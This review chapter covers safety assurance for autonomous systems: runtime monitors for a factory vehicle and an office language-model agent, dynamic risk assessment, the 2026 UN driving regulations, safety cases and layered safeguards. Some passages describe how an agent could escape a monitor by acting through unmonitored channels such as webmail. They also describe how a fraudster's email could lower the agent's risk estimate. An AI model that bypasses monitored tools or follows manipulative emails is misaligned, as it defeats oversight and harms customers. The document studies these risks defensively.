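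Strict labels can also prevent the agent from acting. Any record a language model has read may influence whatever it writes next. If the office agent reads two customers' files in one session, a cautious monitor has to assume that its next message may contain private information from both, so the agent cannot write to either customer. To avoid this, the company could start a new session for each customer or hide unrelated records from the agent.

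Doshi and colleagues tested their rules on a formal model of the calendar agent, using software that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The software soon found leaks in the model without the rules but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still move a meeting and tell the participants. This is evidence that the design is consistent, but the researchers had not yet built a monitor to intercept real tool calls.

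In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) built a prototype for agents that manage cloud computers. The agent submits a request with a stated reason. The monitor checks the request against fixed rules and the actual state of the system, and it also checks the reason. If an agent asks to shut down a server because of high load, but the load is only 15%, the monitor refuses. It also refuses anything it cannot check.

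The test used 10,000 simulated requests, of which 2,500 were unsafe. The rules blocked 2,325 of these and the check on reasons blocked the other 175. The monitor added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. He and Yu say that all 7,500 routine requests were executed, which implies no false alarms.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because He and Yu designed both the monitor and the test. The 175 unsafe requests that got past the rules all gave a reason that contradicted the data, so an unsafe request with a true reason might have succeeded. The guarantee assumes that the agent can act only through monitored tools. If the office agent can open the company's webmail in a browser, a monitor on the "send message" tool will not stop it from sending messages there.

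### Unreliable sensors

Critics point out that the monitor can keep the vehicle away only from people it detects. Saffre and colleagues list several reasons why detection fails. Dirt and water weaken sensors that use light, and uneven ground makes them sway. A person lying down or leaning against a wall is hard to detect. The load may also stick out beyond the outline the engineers assumed.

A monitor has an easier task than the driving program. For example, a laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any object doesn't have to distinguish a worker from a toolbox. Designers can also combine different kinds of sensor with overlapping fields of view, but the monitor and the driving program may still fail together if they share a camera.

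The monitor can also check its own inputs for missing signals and implausible values. The right response to a fault depends on whether a person can take over. Auto GCAS does not intervene if a part it relies on has failed, because a wrong manoeuvre could fly a sound aircraft into the ground and there is normally a pilot to take over. A driverless vehicle has no such backup, so it should usually stop.

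### The cost of stopping

A scanner that stops the vehicle for every toolbox reduces output. If the vehicle stops 30 times an hour and loses ten seconds each time, the factory loses five minutes of work every hour. Staff may then disable the monitor, as workers at the aircraft manufacturer did with their safety scanners.

Designers have to decide whether they would rather accept false alarms or missed detections. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with lift doors. False alarms are tolerable in a lift because passengers can nearly always take the stairs, but it is unacceptable for the doors to fail to detect a person. In a fighter, even rare false alarms could leave pilots without the system's protection.

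Slowing down often takes less time than stopping. With the brakes in the earlier example, the vehicle would begin to slow when a person was 3.2 metres away. If that person kept walking straight towards it, the vehicle would slow to 0.5 metres per second by the time they were 1.2 metres apart, and would then have to stop. But if the person was standing at a bench 2 metres from the vehicle's path, the vehicle could pass slowly, whereas one that could only travel at 1.5 metres per second would have to wait until the person left.

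### When stopping is dangerous

Braking is a good fallback for the factory vehicle because a parked vehicle is usually harmless. Other machines need a different safe state. Hobbs and colleagues mention aeroplanes that fly in a holding circle and spacecraft that move to a safe orbit.

Sometimes the safe state is a landing. AIN (2026) reports the first in-service activation of Garmin's Autoland system, on 20 December 2025. After a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure, the system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at an airport in Colorado. The pilots were conscious throughout but chose to leave the system on.

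A legged robot is harder to stop safely because it falls if the monitor cuts the power, perhaps onto the person the monitor was meant to protect. It has to keep its balance or lower itself to the floor instead, so the fallback needs working motors and sensors as well as time and space.

Even the factory vehicle can stop in the wrong place, such as in front of a fire exit. Whether a state is safe depends on the surroundings, so designing the fallback involves some of the original difficulty. But engineers can test a few fallbacks far more thoroughly than everything a driving program might do. The F-16's Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre, and a related system for avoiding other aircraft has nine.

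Some dangers build up over a series of individually harmless moves. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier work on driving monitors concentrates on immediate dangers, such as collisions. It proposes checking whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. The factory vehicle might avoid every obstacle and then run out of battery, blocking an escape route. To prevent this, the monitor could reject any task that would leave the vehicle without enough charge to reach a parking space.

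### A message has no stopping distance

The vehicle's monitor has about a second in which braking can still prevent the harm. The office agent's monitor can't stop an email once it is sent, so it has to judge the message correctly beforehand. The company can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes to give a person or a slower check time to cancel them. It can also limit the number of recipients and the number of messages per hour. These limits would not prevent the first leak, but they would keep a mistake from reaching thousands of customers.

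Refusing to send a message can also be unsafe, for instance when a customer has reported a dangerous fault. A "must" rule helps if somebody foresaw the situation. A "confirm" rule passes the decision to an employee, but Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many such requests get used to them and stop paying attention.

The content of a message is even harder to control. A rule can check the address, the labels and the amount in a refund command, but it cannot reliably detect a promise of a refund in ordinary prose. The company could ask a second language model to look for such promises. According to Doshi and colleagues, this makes failures less likely but does not rule them out. The company could instead require approved templates for any message about money, which would make the agent less useful. Doshi and colleagues accept this loss of usefulness and recommend agents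 with narrow tasks, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that can do anything.

A monitor also enforces only the limits that somebody has written down. A monitor that keeps the factory vehicle away from people won't stop a badly stacked load from sliding off in a turn. The factory could add a limit on cornering speed, but an agent with a wider range of tasks would need a much longer list of limits. This is one reason some researchers want the agent to estimate the risk of its own actions.

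## Fourth view: have the agent judge risk as it works

A safety monitor enforces limits that engineers worked out beforehand. Some researchers think this is too rigid when danger depends on the situation. If the same left turn is harmless in one aisle and fatal in another, the risk has to be assessed at the moment of turning, and often only the agent can do that. Engineers call this approach dynamic risk assessment. Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, even describes the surroundings as part of the autonomous system.

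Its supporters also hope to make agents faster. As Fraunhofer IESE points out, designers of conventional safety mechanisms usually assume the worst case, so a robot slows down for dangers that are rarely present.

### When a fixed rule causes the accident

Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, gives two examples. In one, a self-driving car follows another car at a safe distance. The car in front swerves around a broken-down truck without braking, and the self-driving car is then too close to the truck to stop, even though it has kept to its distance rule throughout. In the other, an off-road vehicle is climbing a slope when it detects an obstacle. Its collision avoidance slows it down, and it loses traction, starts to slide and may roll over. Wolf suggests that it may be better to hit the obstacle and stop later, where the terrain allows, as expert drivers do.

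Wolf proposes combining dynamic risk management with behaviour-based robotics. A behaviour-based robot runs many small programs side by side, each with its own aim, such as following a path or avoiding obstacles, and a network resolves conflicts between them. These networks are good at trading off contradictory aims but do not assess risk systematically. A running risk estimate could help determine which aim the network prioritises at a given moment. Wolf leaves a demonstration to future work.

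He anticipates the objection that engineers had simply specified both vehicles badly, and replies that specifications will always be incomplete. He is right, but risk estimates will be incomplete too. A program with no concept of a truck hidden behind the car in front cannot estimate the risk it poses.

### Risk structures and a "safety brain"

*Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) sets out a way to build such concepts into a robot. Its basic unit is the risk factor, which divides all possible situations into a safe region, a risky region and an unlabelled region. Events that lead into the risky region are "endangerments", and actions that lead out of it are "mitigations". For the factory vehicle, one factor might be a person near its path. A fitter stepping into the aisle would be an endangerment, and slowing down would be a mitigation.

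A risk structure combines several factors and describes how they depend on each other. Five factors with three regions each give at most 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which are far easier to manage than a million combinations of lighting, floor and load. Engineers assess some of the risks in advance, and the robot reassesses others while it works.

The unlabelled region is a weak point. Gleirscher's permissive approach allows every situation until someone identifies it as dangerous. The opposite approach, which treats every situation as unsafe at the start, can be too restrictive. But for a vehicle that works among people, the permissive approach could allow full speed on a reflective floor that nobody had thought about.

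Engineers can check part of such a system before using it. *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) describes a tool that helps them turn a hazard analysis into a safety controller and mathematically verify a model of that controller. The paper's example is a collaborative robot in a manufacturing cell.

*Machine safety conformance limitations for highly automated and autonomous heavy-duty mobile machinery* (De Koning and Ghabcheloo, 2023) recommends a separate "safety reasoning module" to judge risk. An ordinary safety function has a fixed response, such as stopping a machine when someone breaks a light beam. The module would assess risks from sensor data, using AI or written rules, and select which safety functions to use and when. Marea de Koning also proposes five levels of controllability, based on how well a machine perceives a hazard and how well it can respond compared with a human supervisor. Designers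 could use the levels to decide where they still need a person to intervene.

*Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction*, by de Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo (2025), examines the idea using the example of a tree harvester that feeds logs automatically for inspection. The module would have to stop the process within half a second of detecting danger, according to Tampere University's *Conceptual safety system could protect humans when working with automated machines* (2025). The researchers concluded that existing hardware and software might not reduce the risk enough in this case while also meeting machine safety standards. The module was still a design, and the university said someone would have to build it to find out whether it was useful.

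### From observation to action

The proposals differ in detail, but an agent that judges risk would repeat roughly these steps as it works:

1. Observe the surroundings and its own condition.
2. Estimate the severity and likelihood of harm for each action it could take.
3. Compare each result with a limit set by people.
4. Choose the most useful action within the limit, or go to a safe state if there is none.
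5. Record the estimate, the choice and what happened, so that staff can check the estimates later.

The expected harm R of an action a is:

R(a) = Σ P(e | a, o) × s(e)

Here o stands for the agent's observations, e for a harmful event and s(e) for its severity. P(e | a, o) is the probability of that event if the agent takes action a. The sum covers every harmful event in the agent's risk model.

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, used the events in a bow-tie diagram to estimate risk for a simulated car and a simulated underwater vehicle. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains how the ReSonAte tool works. The researchers estimate in advance how often each threat occurs and how often each safeguard succeeds under different conditions, and store the results in tables. While the vehicle is running, the tool looks up the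 values for the current conditions, calculates a hazard rate λ, and gives the likelihood of the hazard occurring within time t as 1 − e^(−λt). At a rate of 0.002 per minute, the likelihood over ten minutes is about 2%.

When several people are nearby, the agent has to combine the risks of hitting each one. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) treats the people as independent, so the chance of hitting at least one of them is 1 minus the product of the chances of missing each. If the chance of hitting each person is 1%, the total is 4.9% for five people and 5.9% for six. A robot with a 5% limit could pass the group of five but not the group of six.

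These calculations can be fast enough. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a small robot needed at most 45 milliseconds to plan its movements around three other vehicles. At 1.5 metres per second, the factory vehicle would travel about seven centimetres in that time.

### The blind corner

Suppose the factory vehicle is approaching a corner where a rack hides the next aisle. It can continue at 1.5 metres per second, slow down to 0.5, or wait until a camera beyond the corner shows that nobody is there. The numbers in this example are invented.

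The vehicle estimates that somebody is about to step out on 200 of every 100,000 approaches, give or take 100. To be cautious, it uses the upper figure, 300. At full speed it would hit the person in 20% of these cases, and the victim would lose 30 days of work on average. At slow speed it would hit the person in 1% of cases, and the victim would lose two days. The site's managers have set a limit of 7 lost days per 100,000 approaches.

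| | Full speed | Slow speed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay per approach | 0 s | 4 s | 20 s |
| Expected days lost per 100,000 approaches, error of 100 | 1,800 | 6 | 0 |
| Expected days lost per 100,000 approaches, error of 200 | 2,400 | 8 | 0 |

With the smaller error, the vehicle slows down, because that is the quickest option within the limit. Doubling the error raises the upper figure to 400. Driving slowly would then exceed the limit, so the vehicle waits, although its best estimate is still 200.

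If the vehicle had used only its best estimate, the figure for slow speed would have been 4 days in both cases and the choice would not have changed. A larger error therefore makes the vehicle more careful only if its designers design it to allow for the error. Full speed is unacceptable either way, because it would meet the limit only if the vehicle's estimate were at most one person per 100,000 approaches.

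Waiting takes 16 seconds longer than slowing down. Over 100,000 approaches, waiting adds 444 hours and prevents at most 8 lost days, by the vehicle's cautious estimate. Some managers might prefer a higher limit. Under an SMS, whoever has the authority to accept the risk makes that decision.

### Collisions and delays in experiments

Researchers have tested similar choices mostly in driving simulators. Park, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, had a simulated car estimate whether road users hidden from its sensors could reach its path, and lower its speed accordingly. They compared this with a planner that ignored hidden road users and one that assumed the worst. They simulated each of five scenarios 500 times. These are the collision rates and average crossing times in three of them:

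| Scenario | Ignores hidden road users | Estimates the risk | Assumes the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8%, 14.2 s | 6.0%, 20.6 s | 0%, 31.5 s; froze in 70% of runs |
| 3 | 8.6%, 8.8 s | 1.4%, 13.0 s | 0%, 21.6 s |
| 5 | 24.0%, 12.6 s | 10.0%, 13.8 s | 0%, 30.3 s; froze in 98% of runs |

Estimating the risk prevented more than half of the collisions, and the car never froze. However, no factory would accept a vehicle that hit somebody at one corner in ten. The scenarios were deliberately harsh, with a hidden road user crossing the car's route, so the collision rates are much higher than they would be over ordinary journeys. Park and colleagues also gave the car a minimum speed to keep it from freezing, so it had to accept some risk.

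*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested a controller that had to keep the probability of a collision below a preset limit of 5% or 10%. The simulated car approached a crossing where pedestrians stepped out from behind a parked truck. It crossed safely in 98% to 100% of runs across five starting conditions, in roughly half to three quarters of the time that a worst-case controller took. Each condition had only 50 runs, and even 50 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 6%. The controller also had an advantage because its risk estimates came from simulations with the same pattern of pedestrians as the test.

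Simulated collision rates depend heavily on how the simulated people behave. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), 7.5% of runs with the new pedestrian model ended in a collision, compared with 23.3% of runs with the default model in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both rates are higher than in real traffic. Comparisons between planners in the same simulation are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

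A good risk estimate also has limited use if the agent has too little time to react. *OnCue* (2026) tested a planner designed to allow for hidden road users. It collided with a hidden pedestrian in 38% of 29 situations when it had one second to respond, and in none when it had three. For hidden cyclists, the rate fell from 45% to 18%.

There is much less evidence from real machines. Park and colleagues tried two of their scenarios with a converted Hyundai Solati and found that it slowed down earlier than expert drivers did, which made the ride more comfortable but less efficient. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) describes a trial in which ten young men walked towards a robot in a corridor. They started about 30 metres away and knew it was coming, so the trial provides little evidence about blind corners. For warehouse robots, Fraunhofer IESE and the Japanese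 company Hitachi predicted that movement time would fall by 20% where people and robots move in similar directions, but this prediction concerns efficiency rather than injuries.

### Misreading the scene means misjudging the risk

The main objection is that the agent judges risk with the same perception that may have misread the scene. Wolf acknowledges that the decisions still "rely on an uncertain perception". If glare made the factory vehicle mistake the blind corner for open floor, it would estimate that nobody could be hidden there, choose full speed and record that it had stayed within the limit. If this happened on every approach, the expected harm in the example would be 1,200 lost days per 100,000 approaches, about 170 times the limit.

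Supporters have three replies, and the most direct is to improve the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty. An estimate is calibrated if, when the vehicle puts the chance of a hidden person at 1%, somebody is there about 1% of the time. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, use hazard analysis and fault trees to find the conditions that affect object detection in a self-parking car. They combine these conditions with the detector's uncertainty in a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. The car can then become more cautious in difficult conditions even if the detector reports nothing unusual. *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (2023) adds that uncertainty in perception affects the predictions of later components, so a risk assessment has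 to account for this too.

Calibration is hard to check for rare events. If somebody steps out on 200 of every 100,000 approaches, a trial of 1,000 approaches will include only about two. An accurate estimate may also become wrong after the factory changes its lighting.

The agent can also check whether its surroundings are unfamiliar. ReSonAte, for example, calculates risk partly from the output of anomaly detectors, which flag unusual data. This should help with an object the vehicle has never encountered, but it may not help with the reflective floor, which could look much like any other clean floor to the camera.

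A fixed outer limit works even when the agent is confidently wrong. An external safety monitor could hold the vehicle to 0.5 metres per second near the corner, whatever the vehicle's estimate. If glare hid the corner, the expected harm would be 4 lost days instead of 1,200. But the limit has to be independent of the misreading. Park and colleagues' planner cannot exceed its speed limit, but it calculates that limit from the car's own view of the scene.

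The outer limit adds four seconds to every approach, even when the aisle is empty. It also lets the vehicle choose only between slowing down and waiting. A stricter limit reduces what the factory gains from a vehicle that can judge risk for itself.

The office agent could use the same method. Before sending a customer's records, it would estimate the chance that the address belongs to someone else and the harm a leak would cause, then decide whether to send them, leave out the attachment or ask a clerk. But strangers write much of what it reads. A fraudster could write an email that requests the records and makes the request seem routine, lowering the agent's estimate of the risk. A separate program that scored the risk from the customer database alone would be harder to manipulate, but it would miss any warning in the email.

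## Fifth view: approve the maker's safety process and monitor the agents in service

A regulator deciding whether to allow driverless cars on public roads cannot test them on every street they will use. Supporters of the fifth view therefore want the regulator to judge the manufacturer as well as the car. The regulator would examine how the company looks for hazards, why it believes the car is safe, and what it will do if a car already on the road proves unsafe. A 2022 European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles gives the complexity of these systems as the reason for supplementing performance tests with the manufacturer's own documentation and requiring the manufacturer to have a safety management system.

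On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. The rules rely heavily on this approach, and their central document is the safety case.

### Claim, argument and evidence

In a safety case, the manufacturer makes a claim, presents test results, analyses and records as evidence, and gives an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. Test reports alone are not a safety case, because they do not show whether the tests covered the dangers that matter.

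In York's SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues start from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They divide this into two further claims, that the system is safe within its operating limits and that it remains safe outside them. For the first, developers have to show that they have sufficiently mitigated all the hazardous scenarios. A small part of a hypothetical case for the factory vehicle might look like this:

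| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle does not hit people in the cell | It always keeps the separation distance | Scanner tests; braking tests with a full load on dry and oily floors |
| The list of hazardous scenarios is good enough | Analysts examined every command, and shop-floor staff checked the result | STPA records; near misses from a supervised trial |
| The vehicle remains safe outside its operating limits | It recognises unsuitable conditions and stops where it blocks nobody | Tests with glare, darkness and a disconnected camera |

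This layout helps a reviewer find weak points. If the glare tests used only one type of floor, the reviewer can object to that step, and the manufacturer can test other floors without repeating the braking tests. Hawkins and colleagues also mark where developers must separately justify confidence in something the case relies on, such as the list of scenarios. Many of their templates for autonomous systems are for these justifications.

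SACE does not define "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues consider this extremely challenging to define, partly because people may not tolerate the same risk from an autonomous system as from a conventional one. A manufacturer could therefore present a well-argued case for a standard that is too low. The guidance also covers only one system at a time, whereas the factory has several vehicles. Unlike SACE, the UN rules continue to apply after deployment and set a standard, though a vague one.

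### Two UN regulations and their dates

The forum that adopted the rules is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It voted on two parallel regulations because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU countries and Japan. Their authorities approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and they recognise each other's approvals.

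Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a Canadian law firm's summary, describes the GTR as a harmonised standard that each country decides whether and how to put into national law. American and Canadian manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no authority has to approve them before sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. According to UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), China's delegate said that the country's national regulation uses the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

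Press accounts differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* puts the date about a month after the vote. In CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an official of the UN working party responsible for the rules said he expected them to take effect in January 2027.

Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) formally notified them on 30 July 2026, which gave them six months to do so. The treaty has 62 members, so 13 would have to object, and those that voted in June were unanimous. The one-month figure may refer to GTR No. 26, but that date matters little to manufacturers because the GTR has no legal force until a country adopts it.

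Both regulations apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within their operating limits, including those that need a person ready to take over. They are for road vehicles, so they do not cover the factory vehicle.

### What the manufacturer has to show

In March 2026, a delegate from Japan who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on the SMS, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria (UNECE, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

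The manufacturer's SMS must cover the automated driving system from development until after deployment and undergo periodic independent audits. Bennett Jones adds that the obligations extend to suppliers and software developers. This SMS differs from the one a factory or taxi operator uses to manage its own site, but has a similar structure. The UN's draft guidance has sections on safety policy, risk management and safety promotion, which are three of the four components in aviation's Annex 19.

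In the safety case, the manufacturer must argue that the system is free from "unreasonable risk". It has to describe the operating limits in detail, including the area, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The evidence comes from three kinds of testing:

- Simulation can repeat a rare danger thousands of times, but the simulated pedestrians may not behave like real ones.
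- Track tests use the real car and its brakes in situations that the testers have staged.
- Tests on public roads include real traffic, but dangerous situations seldom occur.

Gardner (2026) points out in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single method is sufficient. Manufacturers must also show that their simulations are credible. If an authority doubts the evidence, it may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

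Under the driving requirements in the draft that Sidley quotes, the system "shall not cause a collision", must respond to relevant objects and events, and must try to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements.

### A competent and careful human driver

The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a stricter standard than the average for human drivers, which includes those who are drunk or looking at a phone, but it does not specify how quickly the driver reacts or how far ahead they slow down.

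A British proposal for the guidance, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), says manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard. It allows different methods, such as comparing the car with a reference driver or examining its behaviour, for example whether it slows beside a parked van that could hide a child.

The choice of reference driver can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour when a pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 24 metres, before reaching the pedestrian. A driver who takes 1.25 seconds to react needs about 31 metres and hits the pedestrian at roughly 24 kilometres per hour. An automated car that also hit the pedestrian at that speed would pass if compared with the second driver but fail if compared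 with the first. Both reaction times are invented, but two manufacturers could each defend a different figure.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the United States, objected that nobody can currently quantify this standard, and proposed objective measures for particular scenarios. It also objected to the rule against causing collisions, arguing that blocked sensors, other people's behaviour and the physics of braking make an absolute rule unachievable. It still supported adopting the GTR.

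Its objection to the vague standard is sound. Fixed tests can serve as a minimum alongside the safety case, as in the EU's 2022 regulation. A car that fails to stop for a clearly visible pedestrian in daylight shouldn't be approved, however good the manufacturer's argument is. Regulators have a good reason not to rely on a few fixed tests alone, since a manufacturer could tune a car to pass them without making it safer in other situations.

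### Reporting and recording after approval

Once the cars are in use, manufacturers must monitor them, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. Bennett Jones says manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the operating limits. Manufacturers must also update their hazard analysis with what they learn.

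Each car must carry a data storage system that records safety-related information and protects it from tampering. Authorities must be able to retrieve the data in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret it. If a report blames a pedestrian for a collision, an investigator can check that claim against the recording.

The Alliance thinks some reporting thresholds would produce many useless reports. If "medical attention" counts as an injury, a manufacturer might have to report someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy. A towing threshold has a similar problem, because a modern car may need towing after a minor bump damages a sensor. Too many trivial reports could make serious ones harder to notice. But injuries are so rare that a fleet may drive for a long time before its injury record alone shows a problem.

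In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on safety indicators that do not depend on injuries. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, summarises the work. Researchers used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measures distinguished crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead had an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning that it would indicate higher risk for a random crash than for a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. The data came from human drivers, so the measures may be less useful for automated cars that crash for other reasons.

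### When a whole fleet fails

The Commission also proposed candidate amendments to the UN rules, including an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The existing rules require a way to disable a car's automated driving remotely and keep it off until someone authorises its return. This may be enough for one faulty car, but if a bad software update affects every driverless taxi in a city, switching them all off at once could block junctions and strand passengers. The company would need to decide in advance where the cars should stop, who would move them, and what evidence it would need before restarting them.

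The risk increases as fleets grow. CTV News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that private fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 driverless taxis in 2025, more than double the previous number.

Other amendments would divide responsibilities more clearly between manufacturers and operators, define reportable events with measurable criteria, and require findings from service to lead to corrective action and a review of the approval. If countries adopt them, approval will depend more on how the cars perform after sale. The group responsible for the next phase is due to first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and must deliver its draft proposals by January 2029.

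### Programs that modify themselves

According to Bennett Jones, the UN rules assume that the software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time. Bennett Jones puts this under the heading "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", although the text describes an assumption rather than a ban. The effect is probably the same as a ban for a car that rewrites its own driving program, because its safety case would describe a program that the car no longer runs.

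The assumption is less helpful for small adjustments, such as a car adapting its braking to worn tyres. The experts evidently think this needs more work, since their list for the next phase includes "software parameter adaptation" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

A manufacturer may still retrain the program at its own premises and send out a new version. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that such updates not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" that would regulate AI through the manufacturer's processes for data, development, testing and change control. One stated benefit is that authorities would not have to reapprove every updated model.

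The Dutch proposal would speed up security fixes and other improvements, but it would also require a level of trust in the manufacturer's process that is hard to justify. A good process makes the manufacturer more likely to find any errors that retraining has introduced, but only tests of the new version can show whether there are any.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which will cover the factory vehicle from 20 January 2027, is more permissive about self-modification. If a system with "self-evolving behaviour" uses machine learning to perform a safety function, an independent body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must consider hazards that could arise when the behaviour evolves as intended. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The machine must also allow data about safety-related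 decisions to be recorded.

A factory vehicle could therefore learn better routes in service if it met these conditions. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a program that the manufacturer trained and then froze. The Machinery Regulation has no general requirement for an audited SMS or annual safety reports like those in the UN rules, so the factory may have to arrange more of the monitoring itself.

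### Audits and paperwork

Critics worry that a manufacturer can pass an audit by having the right documents. The Alliance argues that rules about processes do not set a minimum level of safety, and that outside reviewers also rely on subjective judgement. As an industry group, it has an interest in lighter regulation, but changes in the drafting of the guidance partly support its concern. Under one version, manufacturers should develop and maintain staff competence through structured training. A July 2026 proposal would shift the focus to whether training plans exist and are kept up to date. An auditor can check a plan much more easily than competence, but a plan does not show that an engineer can recognise a dangerous test result.

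Britain has found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Two authorities could therefore assess the same car differently, even though a car that one of them approves can be sold in the other's country.

The guidance is meant to make assessments more consistent by giving explanations and examples, without adding obligations. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows that the forum may adopt it in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 will probably be in force by then, so the first authorities to apply the regulation may have to work from a draft of the guidance.

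### When the manufacturer writes its own case

The manufacturer knows more about the car than any reviewer and has a financial reason to present it favourably. It may choose easy scenarios or explain away a bad result without intending to deceive. Where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, cars may go on sale before any outsider has examined the safety argument.

Reviewers also need enough expertise to challenge a manufacturer's safety case. Japan has raised this as a difficulty for "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. It is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. A manufacturer that uses separate programs can argue that one detects pedestrians and another keeps the car away from them, but a manufacturer that uses a single model may have to rely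 much more on tests of the whole car.

Regulators reply that they have evidence beyond the manufacturer's word. Auditors examine its processes, authorities can order more tests, and reports from the road may contradict the safety case. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party, told AFP that the regulation was "not a compromise on safety". The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not definitive proof that the technology is safe.

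These checks should work well for faults that cause frequent near misses, if the manufacturer reports them honestly. They are weaker against a rare fault whose first sign is a death. They also require an authority that has the staff to read the reports and is willing to suspend an approval.

The company with the office agent could ask its supplier for similar assurances in the contract: a safety case for customer correspondence, advance notice of model changes, and reports of serious failures at other customers. Those reports would be especially useful because one company sees only a small share of what can go wrong. A small customer may not have the bargaining power to get these assurances. It would then have to write its own safety case, using tests on its own mail and the limits it has set on the agent's permissions.

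## Do layered safeguards fail separately?

A factory could give its self-driving vehicle an on-board anomaly detector, a second collision sensor, an operator with a remote override and an emergency stop button. If each safeguard fails once in ten demands, and for unrelated reasons, all four will fail together once in 10,000 demands. If they always fail for the same reason, they will fail together once in ten demands, and the four will protect no better than one.

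The five views disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether safeguards fail separately. Engineers who extend the existing SMS often add safeguards and count on each to reduce the risk further. Leveson's approach is to look for a single cause, such as production pressure, that could weaken several safeguards at once. A safety monitor, or an agent's own estimate of risk, is useful only if it still works when the agent is about to choose a bad action.

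### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots estimate the combined effect of safeguards with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They first estimate how often an initiating event, such as a faulty gauge, happens. They then multiply that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it will not work when needed. The result is the expected frequency of the accident. If that frequency is above the site's target, the site needs another safeguard or a more dependable one.

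Chambers adapted LOPA for the factory vehicle. In one row of his worksheet, drift causes a navigation error that leads to a collision. He puts the error at 0.1 a year, or once in ten years, and lists four safeguards:

| Safeguard | Probability of failure on demand | Chambers's note on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector on the vehicle | 0.1 | May fail together with the driving AI if both learned from similar data |
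| Remote override by an operator | 0.1 | Depends on the operator's fatigue and speed of response |
| Separate LiDAR-based collision avoidance | 0.01 | A different sensor and algorithm make a shared failure less likely |
| Hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software, but an operator has to press it |

The expected frequency of a collision is therefore:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 a year

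That is one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000 years. The inputs are illustrative, not measured.

The result also covers only one initiating event. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) discusses accidents that can begin in several ways. If ten events could each lead to a collision once in a million years, a collision would be expected once in 100,000 years.

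### Counting one safeguard twice

Chambers recorded his doubts about independence in the notes, but his multiplication does not account for them. He concluded from the study that independence "cannot be assumed", because AI failures can spread from one piece of software to another. The recalculations below, which are not his, show how much this could matter.

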